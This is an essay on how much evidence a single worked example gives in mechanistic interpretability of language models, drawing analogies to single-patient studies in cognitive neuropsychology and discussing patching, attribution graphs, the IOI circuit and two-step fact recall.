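# How Much Evidence One Worked Example Provides in Mechanistic Interpretability

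## Examples from one prompt and studies of one patient

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a neural network computes its outputs, by finding the parts that matter and working out what each one does. Most of this research now studies large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Many of its best-known findings rest on worked examples, in which a researcher analyses how the model produced its output for one piece of text or a few chosen ones.

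Cognitive neuropsychology has relied on single cases for far longer than mechanistic interpretability has. Its researchers study people whose mental abilities have broken down, often after a stroke, to learn how undamaged minds work, and much of their evidence comes from one person at a time. Since the 1980s they have argued about what one patient can show about everyone else. A paper that reports a result on one prompt invites a similar inference, from one closely studied case to many that nobody has examined.

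### Looking inside a model

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model processes a prompt, the text a person gives it. The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words (Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four), and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model in turn revises these lists, and the revision at each position in the text can use information from the positions before it. The list for a given token at a given layer is called an activation. The model uses the final layer's activation to score every token in its vocabulary, picks the next token based on those scores, and runs again for the token after that.

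A single unit in an activation rarely has just one meaning. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore work with features, which are patterns of internal activity that a researcher takes to represent something a person can name. For instance, on a prompt containing the word "Digital", they found three features that respond to that word in different contexts.

A circuit is a set of connected components that carries out a particular computation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head, a component that moves information between positions, copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together and raises the score of "Prize". Real circuits, such as the much-studied one for indirect object identification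 (IOI), are messier. IOI is the task of completing "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary".

Ablation, the crudest way to test whether a component of a model matters, means switching the component off or replacing its activity. It is the counterpart of a brain lesion. In the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah cites a game-playing agent that researchers blinded to one particular enemy by ablating features, while its other skills stayed intact. Researchers can replace a component's activity with zero, with its average over a large body of text, or with its activity on a different prompt. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) relies mainly on the third method. Zeros and averages can push the network into states it never normally enters, which makes it impossible to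 tell whether the damage came from losing the component or from the unusual state.

In activation patching, a researcher copies internal activations from one run of a model into another. For example, a model might complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher saves the activations from the Eiffel Tower prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one activation, at one layer and one token, replaced by the saved one. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried enough information to change the answer in this context. If the answer doesn't change, either the information was elsewhere or the copied activation works only together with another one that the researcher didn't copy.

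The choice of prompts limits what patching can find. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two people. It misses any component that behaves the same way on both prompts, such as one that marks the answer as a country. More generally, Heimersheim and Nanda hold that a patching result applies only to the distribution of prompts used to obtain it and doesn't support claims about the model's behaviour outside that distribution.

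An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues introduce theirs with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which names an invented institution and which an 18-layer model completed with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, starting at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each runs through features that promote the word's first letter in the right place, and all three end at "DAG". To draw the graph, the researchers replace parts of the model with a more readable substitute, hold the model's attention pattern fixed, and correct the substitute's errors so that its output on this prompt matches the real model's exactly. They liken the result to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a curve near one point and departs from it further away. An attribution graph is therefore local, and it is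 also incomplete. It doesn't show why the model moved information from one position to another, and pruning removes about nine in ten nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by a fifth. Ameisen and colleagues therefore test their graphs by intervening on the real model. When they suppressed the features for one of the words, the features for its initial letter weakened too, as expected from the graph.

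### A study of one patient

Caramazza and Coltheart's *Cognitive Neuropsychology twenty years on* defines the field as the use of people with impaired cognition to learn about normal cognitive processes. The researcher wants a theory of, for example, which components people use to build sentences and which pathways connect them. Some patients who speak ungrammatically have trouble with function words such as "of" and "the" but not with word endings. Others show the reverse, which makes the pair a double dissociation. A researcher who meets one of these patients asks which theories of sentence construction allow the patient's pattern of errors and which rule it out.

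Studies of one patient are slow. Medina and Fischer-Baum explain in *Single-case cognitive neuropsychology in the age of big data* that the experimenter cannot choose where the lesion falls and must first find out what has gone wrong. This usually takes months or even years of experiments, many designed for that one patient. Willing patients are hard to find, another stroke can end a study early, and a successful study typically produces one publication.

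In one of their examples, a patient known as BL had lost the upper left part of the visual field and saw objects near the blind region as severely stretched. Brain imaging showed that BL's primary visual cortex was intact but had lost part of its input. Objects in the lower left of BL's view activated the whole of this area on the right side of the brain, whereas in other people they activated only its upper part. This spread of activity fitted the stretching that BL reported and provided a mechanism for it. This evidence came from one patient, but the researchers used two quite different methods.

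Neuropsychologists disagree about whether averaging over patients works as well as studying them individually. Researchers who study single patients still need assumptions to generalise to other people, mainly that healthy people share the same basic cognitive organisation.

### What counts as one case in a model

Philosophers and psychologists call research idiographic when it aims to describe one particular case, and nomothetic when it aims to find laws that hold across cases. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, applies the distinction to language models. A list of the attention heads that perform some function in GPT-2 may be enough for an idiographic purpose, but it is only a start for a nomothetic one, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary and the head with the same number in another model may do something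 else. Trott considers interpretability arguably nomothetic.

A study of one case can be idiographic or nomothetic, depending on its purpose. A neurologist who tests a patient to plan that patient's therapy is doing idiographic work, but a neuropsychologist could run the same tests on the same patient to refute a theory of reading, which would be nomothetic. Worked examples can also serve either purpose. An engineer may only want to know why a model gave a customer a bad answer, and a graph for that prompt could be the right tool even if it supports no general claim.

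If a study of one case aims at a general conclusion, it matters what the case is an example of. Trott's unit is the model instance, a network with a particular architecture, starting parameters and training data, though a footnote adds that prompts could also be varied. Works that borrow openly from the study of brain damage also tend to treat the network as the patient. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compares brain lesions with causal interventions on networks, and *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) proposes a "neuropsychology" of language models, in which researchers damage a model and look for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury.

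One prompt resembles one test item given to one patient. A patient in a single-patient study answers hundreds of items, and one misread word would not be enough to support a theory of reading. Readers may be tempted to treat one prompt as equivalent to one patient, but this overstates the evidence that a worked example provides.

| Level | Study of a patient | Study of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Population | People in general | Language models in general |
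| Individual | One brain-damaged person | One trained model, whole or with a part ablated |
| Task | Reading words aloud | Two-digit addition, or IOI |
| Item | The word "yacht" | The prompt "36+59=" |
| Response | One attempt at the word | One output from one run |

Researchers usually name a circuit after a task (the "IOI circuit"), which suggests a claim about every sentence of that type. The sentences they tried are therefore the items, and the task is the set those items came from.

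A worked example provides more evidence about a single item than a patient's answer does. The patient's answer is a word or a button press, while a worked example includes both the answer and a record of much of the machinery that produced it. Even a pruned attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. But all this detail is about one item, and statisticians commonly warn against assuming that it is equally strong evidence about others.

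### Why a few items can mislead

*Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the warning with a cat food test. A tester serves two recipes a day for 28 days, records 56 meals, and finds that the cats ate somewhat more of recipe 2, but only seven cats took part. Because each cat has its own tastes, the 56 meals provide less evidence about cats in general than 56 meals from 56 cats would. By the same reasoning, the thousands of measurements in an attribution graph provide less evidence about prompts in general than the same number from many prompts would, because they all come from one prompt.

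Experimental psychologists had long taken this precaution with people. In 1973 Herbert Clark, a Stanford psychologist of language, argued that they should also take it with words and sentences, which have idiosyncrasies just as participants do. He called the failure to do so the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. A fixed effect stays constant across the whole population of interest, unlike a random effect, which varies. The fallacy is to treat the particular words in an experiment as if any other words would have given the same result.

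*Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) retells the thought experiment that Clark used, which goes back to a 1964 paper by Coleman. Suppose that people handle nouns and verbs equally well. Experimenter A draws some nouns and verbs at random, tests a group of people on them, and finds a statistically significant advantage for nouns. Experimenter B draws different words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Both have done the arithmetic correctly, and each result is true of the words tested. Their mistake is to generalize from those words to all nouns and verbs.

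Testing more people would not have fixed those studies. Suppose words of the same class differ in difficulty with variance σ², and each experimenter uses *n* nouns and *n* verbs. The measured gap between nouns and verbs is then the true gap, plus an error due to the people, plus an error due to the words. The error due to the words has variance 2σ²/*n*, so testing ten times as many people shrinks only the other error. With one noun and one verb, no analysis can separate the peculiarities of the two words from a difference between their classes.

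In simulations, Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found that tests that allow for variation only among people, or only among items, can in extreme cases produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. Barr and colleagues credit Clark's paper with changing standards in the psychology of language, where researchers had to show that an effect held across items as well as participants. Later statistical models estimate both kinds of variation at once. But in *The generalizability crisis*, Tal Yarkoni complains that psychologists routinely model differences between people and seldom do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites.

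Ball and colleagues extended the argument to language models. They asked GPT-4 to count how often a word appeared in a list, using 500 new lists for each condition. For 20-word lists of "mango" and "peach", the model was right 48.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 76.2% when a reworded question came after it. With the original wording but the words "airedale" and "aspidistra", it was right 29.6% of the time. Sampling error on 500 trials is at most about 4.4 percentage points either way. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and its scores are outdated, but *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) still lists sensitivity to wording and formatting among the hazards of studying models by prompting them.

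These results measure accuracy, while worked examples describe mechanism. A model may use the same circuit for both wordings but fail more often on one, or it may use different circuits that work equally well. The mango experiment therefore doesn't show that a model's circuits change with the phrasing of a question, but it does give us reason not to assume that they stay the same. Ball and colleagues make the more general point that intuitions developed from experience with people are a poor guide to which changes make no difference to a language model.

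### What favours the model researcher

Single-patient work is difficult partly because the subject is a person. Researchers who study models are much better off in this respect, and Olah's essay is largely a list of their advantages.

Interpretability researchers can repeat an observation exactly. Olah points out that recordings from an artificial network have no noise and that its neurons do not tire, so a researcher who forgot to measure something can return to the same neurons and find them unchanged. The text a model writes is less stable, because models commonly pick each token partly by chance. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that a single output may be far from what the same prompt usually yields, and treats relying on one sample as an error related to Clark's fallacy. Sampling again takes little effort and addresses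 this problem, but repeated runs of one prompt are still observations of one item.

Interpretability researchers also have a record of the undamaged system, since every ablation comes with a run of the intact model for comparison. A neuropsychologist nearly always meets the patient after the injury and has to infer what came before. Medina and Fischer-Baum mention a rare exception, a person who took part in a picture-naming study with electrical recording from the brain both before and after a stroke. After the stroke, this person had trouble finding words, and the recordings had changed most between 250 and 450 milliseconds after each picture appeared, which is when existing theory placed the retrieval of a word's sounds.

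Unlike natural brain damage, an ablation is reversible and the researcher chooses its site. For the next run, the researcher can start from the intact model and remove something else. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) makes the related point that such interventions let researchers test hypotheses about cognitive mechanisms that would be difficult or impossible to test with human participants.

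Researchers can also study identical copies of a network. Olah and his collaborators can all examine the same car-detecting unit in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, whereas a neuroscientist who reports an interesting neuron soon loses access to it and can never pass it on. This advantage depends on access to the network's weights, and those of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the two models in *Circuit Tracing*, are not public. Copies are also not additional individuals, so a hundred laboratories that rerun the same analysis on the same network have checked the analysis a hundred times but have still studied the equivalent of one patient.

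Most important for Clark's problem, the supply of further items is almost unlimited. The mango-and-peach lists of length 20 alone number just over a million (2²⁰). At 15 seconds a list, a patient would need more than 4,000 hours to complete them.

Even with enough prompts, analysing them can be difficult. Before building their software, Lincroft and colleagues ran a workshop for thirteen philosophy graduate students, none of whom had a background in machine learning research. The students learned a technique that shows which token the model's internal state is closest to at each layer. Nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting on prompts of their own. One wrote "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" rank highly at several layers before "co", presumably the start of "copilot", came top at the final layer. This hints at a stereotype that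 the output alone would have hidden. But the same student was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions" about trends in the model's behaviour, and another generated more variants than there was time to read. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that novices struggled more with designing general experiments than with the technique. Experts face a similar bottleneck in analysis. Ameisen and colleagues grouped features by hand because none of the automated methods they tried could produce all the groupings they needed.

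### Four claims behind one example

A single prompt in *Circuit Tracing* can seem to establish many different things. Given "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95. In the attribution graph, one path computes the final digit from the 6 and the 9, others carry the approximate size of the sum, and they combine at the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model confidently answered 98, which keeps the correct tens digit but has the final digit of 9+9. When they suppressed the features for the 9, it answered 91, although the final digit of 6+6 would give 92. *Circuit Tracing* advises skepticism about interpreting the digits this way.

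A reader might come away from this with any of four beliefs:

- **This happened on this prompt.** Given 36+59, Haiku combined a last-digit path with paths for rough size. The claim is idiographic, and it already depends on trust in the method, because the graph depicts a simplified stand-in for the model. The interventions are the evidence that the real network works in a similar way.
- **The model can do this.** Haiku possesses machinery for adding in this manner. How often that machinery operates is left open.
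- **The model usually does this.** This is a claim about prevalence, the share of a defined population of prompts on which a mechanism operates. Somebody has to define the population. It might be the 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 in the "calc:" format, or it might be the sums that turn up inside invoices and word problems, and the share could differ a good deal between them.
- **Language models do this.** Now the population consists of models, and Haiku is one individual in it. The verb is also ambiguous, since "do" might mean that language models can add this way or that they usually do.

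Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for another. Testing Haiku on a million more sums would show how common the mechanism is in Haiku, but not whether other models use it. Testing fifty models on the single prompt 36+59 would show how widely they share a way of doing that sum, which might not be how they add in general. Authors rarely say which claim they intend, and ordinary English doesn't require them to. The sentence "the model adds by combining a rough size with an exact final digit" could naturally express any of the first three.

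## What one example can prove and what it can refute

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably need two steps, first recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. A language model might take the same two steps, or it might have been trained on so many similar sentences that it goes straight from Dallas to Austin. Both routes give the same answer, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which one it used. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Haiku, did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). Other teams have since studied the same question in other models.

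### How Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph for the prompt and grouped its features by hand according to meaning. One group represents Dallas, one Texas and one the word "capital". A fourth group, "say a capital", promotes the names of capitals in general as outputs, and a fifth, "say Austin", promotes that one name. In the graph, the Dallas features activate the Texas features, and the "capital" features activate the "say a capital" features. The Texas and "say a capital" features then raise the score of "Austin", partly through the "say Austin" features. "Texas" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the Texas features are the evidence for an intermediate step.

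The graph also contains direct connections from the Dallas features to "Austin" that skip the state. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that on this prompt Haiku both reasons in two steps and uses a shortcut.

Because an attribution graph describes a simplified substitute for the model, Lindsey and colleagues tested their account on Haiku itself. They fixed the groups and labels first, then inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual activity. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected "say a capital". Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" but had little effect on the Texas features. Haiku's answers also changed in sensible ways. It named the capitals of other states when the Dallas features were inhibited, and gave completions that were not capitals when "say a capital" was inhibited. The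 researchers put most weight on these changes in the answer, because their method holds some of the model's activity at chosen values, which guarantees part of the agreement between the graph and the other features.

The researchers then changed the intermediate step without changing the prompt. They first identified the features that represented California by running the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced that answer. Similar swaps with other places also changed the output, though places that are not US states needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because their features are less compatible with the mechanism this prompt activates.

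These results are good evidence that Haiku used two-step reasoning on this prompt, although the inhibition tests and the swap don't show how much of the support for "Austin" came through Texas and how much through the shortcut. Haiku can therefore reason this way, since one instance is enough to show that a model can do something. The swap broadens this conclusion slightly by showing that the step from a state to its capital is not specific to Texas, since California features from the Oakland prompt worked on the Dallas prompt.

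The Dallas and Oakland prompts don't show whether Haiku usually finds capitals in two steps, because two prompts in one format aren't enough to estimate how often it does. They give even less support to the claim that language models in general do this, since Haiku is one model.

Lindsey and colleagues call their case studies "existence proofs — concrete evidence that specific mechanisms operate in certain contexts", and add that they suspect similar mechanisms elsewhere but cannot guarantee it. They got satisfying insight from their graphs on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Yet they also write in their introduction that Haiku "routinely" uses several intermediate reasoning steps. A collection of existence proofs can't establish what the model usually does, though the claim may well be true, and the researchers had seen many more graphs than they published.

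### Some, none, most and all

The neuropsychologist Elkhonon Goldberg made the logical point about brain-damaged patients in *Rise and Fall of Modular Orthodoxy* (1995), where he attacked the view that the cortex consists of separate modules. Supporters of that view relied on rare patients with strong dissociations, who had lost one ability almost completely and kept another, and they often claimed that even one such patient proved a theoretical point. Goldberg replied that a proof that something exists shows only that there is at least one instance of it. This refutes the claim that the thing is impossible, but doesn't imply that it is common or universal.

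Let M(x) mean that a mechanism operates on prompt x. A worked example establishes M(a) for one prompt a. This proves that the mechanism operates on some prompt, ∃x M(x), and refutes the claim that it operates on none, ∀x ¬M(x). It doesn't settle whether the mechanism operates on every prompt, ∀x M(x). A prompt b on which the mechanism is absent gives ¬M(b), which refutes ∀x M(x) but doesn't settle whether the mechanism operates on any other prompt.

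| Claim about a large set of prompts | After one prompt with the mechanism | After one prompt without it |
|---|---|---|
| None have it | False | Open |
| Some have it | True | Open |
| Most have it | Open | Open |
| All have it | Open | False |

Suppose the set contains 100 prompts. Before anyone checks, the mechanism could operate on any number of them from 0 to 100. One positive case rules out 0, and one negative case rules out 100. Either way, one observation eliminates one of 101 possibilities, which is very little unless a theory depended on exactly that number.

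The value of an existence proof depends on what people believed beforehand. Goldberg considers it undeniably important to theory if the prevailing belief was that the thing is impossible, and of limited use otherwise. By that standard, the Dallas example is less important than its fame suggests, because Lindsey and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models recall facts in two steps.

In another, stronger case study by Lindsey and colleagues, Haiku had to write a line of verse to rhyme with "grab it", and it ended the line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Haiku wrote the first word of the line, and when they inhibited the "rabbit" features, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". Earlier evidence that language models plan ahead was limited, so one clear case of planning mattered more. The researchers also report finding planned words in about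 half of the poems they investigated. A single poem could not have shown how common planning was.

An existence proof may also establish something other than what the investigator thinks it does. Goldberg, a native speaker of Russian who moved to the United States as a young adult, never learned the names of many flowers and fishes in either Russian or English. If Goldberg had a stroke, an examiner might find these words missing in both languages and report a selective loss. The gap would be real, but the stroke would not have caused it, and it would not be evidence about how the brain stores words.

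### The Dallas question in other models

A worked example can go wrong in a similar way if a researcher finds a pattern in the model's activity but mistakes its role. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, put the Dallas question to Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google model with 34 layers, and translated the activation at each position and layer into words. "Texas" was readable in two places: at the token "Dallas" from layer 6, and at the last token, "is", from layer 23. Swapping Texas for California at "Dallas" made the model answer "Sacramento", but the same swap at the last token made it answer "California", which is not a capital. Across 40 pairs of US prompts, swapping the state at the city's name gave the new state's capital 92% of the time, compared with at most 8% for swaps at the last token. A researcher who had only read "Texas" at the last token could therefore have wrongly concluded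 that the model was using it there to find the capital.

These tests also bear on prevalence, because Zahedi and colleagues ran them on every question that Gemma answered correctly, which was 25 of 46 about US cities and 30 of 51 about cities elsewhere. For the cities outside the US, swapping the country redirected the answer 98% of the time, which shows that Gemma can get from a country to its capital. But in 77% of these questions the capital became readable at the last token no later than the country did, as it would if Gemma had memorised a link from city to capital. This timing suggests that Gemma often doesn't need the country. The two results are compatible if Gemma has both a direct route and one through the country, as Haiku does on the Dallas prompt with the state.

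Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, come closer to a claim about what a model usually does. They wrote 100 questions of the Dallas type for another Google model, Gemma-2-2B. In fifty, the intermediate place was a US state, with one question per state, and in the other fifty it was a country. A language model then grouped the features in each graph and found a group for the intermediate place in 97 of the 100. In two of the remaining graphs it missed features that were present, and in the third the pruned graph had none. Suppressing the group made the correct answer less likely, and doubling the group's activity made the correct answer more likely, even on questions that Gemma got wrong.

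A claim about what "usually" happens needs this kind of evidence, a count from a stated population. The population is still narrow, though, and the count is the number of graphs that contain the intermediate place. The number in which the two-step path outweighs a shortcut could be different.

The finding also held in a different model, which is evidence for the claim about language models in general. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using individual neurons instead of features. They traced 257 influential neurons on the Dallas question and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that matched the ones in Haiku. Changing the activity of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and when the researchers suppressed the Texas neurons, Llama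 named the capitals of other states.

Arora and colleagues also tried 50 questions about state capitals. Adjusting a single neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state for more than half of them. So the step from state to capital depends on the same neuron across many prompts, at least in Llama.

An intermediate state influences the answer in Haiku, Llama and the two versions of Gemma. Four models are enough to dismiss the suspicion that the finding was a quirk of Haiku or of Anthropic's tools, but they are a small sample and show only that this happens in some language models.

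### One patient against a theory

A single case can provide much stronger evidence against a general claim than for one. Nickels, Howard and Best (2012), in *On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology*, give an example from research on reading. After brain damage, people with phonological dyslexia can still read familiar words but have trouble reading invented words such as "blick". They also tend to do badly on tasks that involve speech sounds but no reading, such as picking out the first sound of a spoken word. According to one theory, damage to the processing of speech sounds causes the reading problem. In support of this theory, a study of people with reading impairments had found that those who did worse on the sound tasks also read fewer invented words correctly.

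Two patients, M.M.G. and H.B., had severe difficulties with speech sounds. Both were impaired at repeating nonwords, remembering strings of digits and separating out the first sound of a nonword. The theory predicts that both would read nonwords badly. M.M.G. did, but H.B. read them with normal accuracy and speed, even though his difficulties with sounds were as severe as M.M.G.'s.

M.M.G.'s case fits the theory but can't prove it, for the reason Goldberg gave. H.B.'s case refutes the claim that a severe phonological impairment necessarily causes a problem with reading nonwords, but not the weaker claim that such impairments often cause reading problems or make them more likely. It doesn't prove any rival theory either, though it is consistent with one suggested by Howard and Nickels, who reported both patients. They suggested that cause and effect might run the other way: healthy people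 use their knowledge of spelling to help with tasks about sounds, so people who lose that knowledge do worse on those tasks.

The earlier study could not have found a patient like H.B., who read normally despite a phonological impairment, because it included only people with reading impairments. Nickels and colleagues argue that a test of the causal claim should select people for their phonological impairment, regardless of how well they read.

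A single patient can test some of a theory's predictions but not others. If a model of word production allows only certain rates of each type of error, one patient whose rates fall outside those limits counts against it. The same model might also predict that two kinds of error rise and fall together across patients. One patient can neither confirm nor refute that prediction, because a correlation can only be measured across several people. Nickels and Howard tested a prediction of this sort on a series of patients, and it failed.

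Any exception can be challenged. H.B. might have found another way of doing the task that bypassed the damaged process, and a different patient might have had a bad day. Nickels and colleagues hold that exceptions should not be accepted or rejected blindly. The result has to be robust and appear again on retesting. They also warn against explaining an exception away too easily. Giving extra tests only to the patient who doesn't fit might reveal a hearing problem, but the investigator wouldn't know whether the patients who do fit have the same problem. The extra tests should therefore go to everyone.

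Researchers who study models can guard against flukes by rerunning the prompt or trying many similar ones. Alternative strategies are harder to rule out, since even on the Dallas prompt the model seems to reach its answer by two routes.

### Prompts on which the IOI algorithm should fail

Researchers have put the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small through a test much like H.B.'s. Wang and colleagues, who discovered the circuit, described it as a simple algorithm: find all the names so far, remove any that occur more than once, and output the one that is left. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", John occurs twice, so the algorithm outputs Mary.

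Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues added "Mary was happy" right after the mention of the store (*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024). Both names now occur twice, so the algorithm removes both. A longer version also adds "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary occurs three times. If the circuit suppresses the most repeated name, it should now answer "John".

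The experiment used 200 prompts of each type, run first on the intact model and then on the circuit alone, with every path outside the circuit ablated. The score is the difference between the log probabilities of the right name and the wrong one, so zero means the two names are equally likely.

| Prompts | Intact model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original (Mary once) | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
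| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The intact model did worse on the altered prompts but still gave the right name a higher probability, with a score of 2.12, or odds of about 8 to 1. This refutes the claim that GPT-2 small always solves the task by removing repeated names, and the result is unlikely to be due to chance because it comes from 200 prompts. It does not refute the claim that the model removes repeated names when only one name is repeated.

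The circuit should have failed on the new prompts, but it outperformed the model it came from. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the test procedure. Only John is repeated in the original prompts, so the circuit's heads for detecting repetition take their input from the second "John", and the researchers had ablated the paths from all other words to those heads. This prevented the heads from detecting the second "Mary" in the new prompts, so the circuit suppressed John every time and gave the right answer. The researchers named this effect "S2 Hacking", after their label for the second mention of the subject. If they had looked only at the circuit's score, they might have concluded that the circuit could handle the new prompts by itself.

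The circuits found in the intact model on the altered prompts contained all 26 components and all 110 connections of the original circuit, plus 10 new connections when Mary occurs twice and 20 when she occurs three times. These circuits reproduced 77% and 78% of the model's score, respectively. The original set of components therefore generalised well, although the description of what they do did not.

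Later research has made the original description look too simple even for the prompts it was based on. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), Franco, Rohr and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each prompt. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters, depending on which of the two names came first. The same head copies the correct name to the output in both clusters, but it receives different information from earlier heads, which mark the correct name as the second item when it comes second and rely on more general cues about sentence structure when it comes first. In the similarly small Pythia-160M, the circuits clustered by the wording of the sentence instead. A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals between heads, and Franco and colleagues treat these descriptions as suggestive.

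The phrase "the IOI circuit" also implies that there is only one, a claim that finding one circuit can't prove but finding a second would refute. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for sets of connections that could do the task with everything else switched off, and penalised the search for reusing connections it had already found. Two of the sets they found, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, had only 96 in common. Using either set alone, the model chose the right name every time. With either set removed, it chose correctly about 46% of the time, close to guessing.

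Chen and colleagues conclude that a discovered circuit is one valid realisation among many. But switching off about 96% of a network's connections is an extreme ablation. Success under those conditions shows that a set of connections can do the task, but not that the intact model does it that way. The damage from removing each set suggests that both sets matter, but it doesn't show that each works independently in normal use.

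The claim that language models in general solve IOI as GPT-2 does also has counterexamples. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares three models of about a billion parameters and finds three different mechanisms. In the Pythia model, ablating the heads that attend to the previous token cut performance by 82 percentage points. Ablating the heads whose attention patterns resemble those of GPT-2's answer-copying heads improved performance by 7 points, so identifying Pythia's circuit by its resemblance to GPT-2's would have picked out heads that lower performance.

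## Assumptions needed to generalise from one case

Pythia does not solve IOI the way GPT-2 does, so generalising from GPT-2 to Pythia would have been a mistake. Any generalisation from one case to others depends on assumptions about what the cases have in common, and neuropsychologists have argued for forty years about the assumptions they rely on. Alfonso Caramazza set out four, modularity, fractionation, transparency and universality, in a 1984 paper on classifying patients with aphasia and in *On drawing inferences about the structure of normal cognitive systems* (1986).

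### What each assumption does

Suppose a stroke leaves a patient with phonological dyslexia, able to read familiar words but not invented ones. A researcher concludes that healthy readers have a separate process for turning letters into sounds. This conclusion depends on all four assumptions.

Modularity is the assumption that the mind consists of components with distinct jobs. If it is false, the patient's loss is still real, but it may not correspond to any component. Goldberg, for example, thinks that functions change gradually across the cortex and that the named syndromes are only rough divisions of a continuum.

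Fractionation is the assumption that brain damage can impair one component of the mind and spare others. A mind could have distinct components that no stroke ever impairs separately, perhaps because their neurons are intermingled. Every patient would then lose some of each component's function, and researchers could not identify the components from the pattern of losses.

Transparency is the assumption that damage removes parts without creating new ones or reorganising the rest. Kosslyn and Intriligator (1992), in *Is Cognitive Neuropsychology Plausible?*, restate Caramazza's reasoning as an equation, M* = M + L, in which M is the normal system, L is a local lesion and M* is the damaged system. The researcher observes how M* performs and works back to M. This inference fails if the surviving parts have turned into a new system, because the patient may then be reading, for example, in a way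 that no healthy person does.

Universality is the assumption that everyone has the same basic cognitive organisation. Without it, a conclusion drawn from one stroke patient could be true of that patient before the stroke and false of everyone else.

Of these assumptions, only transparency is specific to research on damaged brains. Fischer-Baum and Campana point out in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology* that standard brain imaging of groups also relies on modularity and universality.

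Coltheart (2017), in *The assumptions of cognitive neuropsychology*, reviewed all four and concluded that they remain defensible. Fischer-Baum and Campana argue that the best support for them is the field's success. They say other methods have confirmed theories that began with patients, which would be surprising if the assumptions were badly wrong. But Kosslyn and Intriligator argue that it is hard to tell whether the field is succeeding, and that very few insights about normal cognition have come from patients alone. Even if the argument from success is right, it supports the assumptions only in general, not for a particular patient. Researchers who study language models, however, can often test the assumptions on the specific case they are studying.

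### Two bilinguals and a stroke

Goldberg's objection to universality draws partly on personal experience. When tired or drunk, Goldberg loses concrete English words, such as the names of household utensils, but keeps abstract ones. In Russian, Goldberg's native language, Goldberg loses the abstract words and keeps most of the concrete ones. A friend in California, a psychologist and native English speaker who also speaks Russian, has equally strong dissociations that differ in their details.

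If either of them had a stroke, the dissociation an examiner reported would depend on which person had the stroke and on which side of the Atlantic they were tested. Like the missing names of flowers and fishes, the dissociation would result from personal history.

Goldberg compares a person's abilities to a landscape and brain damage to a flood that covers the valleys but spares the peaks. A researcher who assumes that the abilities were equally strong before the damage will conclude that the damage was selective. Bilingualism is fairly uncommon, but Goldberg argues that other people have other peculiarities, and that people with some peculiarity may outnumber those without one.

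A defender of universality could reply that the assumption is about how minds are organised, and that two people can store words in the same way while knowing different words. That is fair, but it helps only if the researcher knows what the patient could do before the stroke. With a language model, the researcher can find this out by running the intact version.

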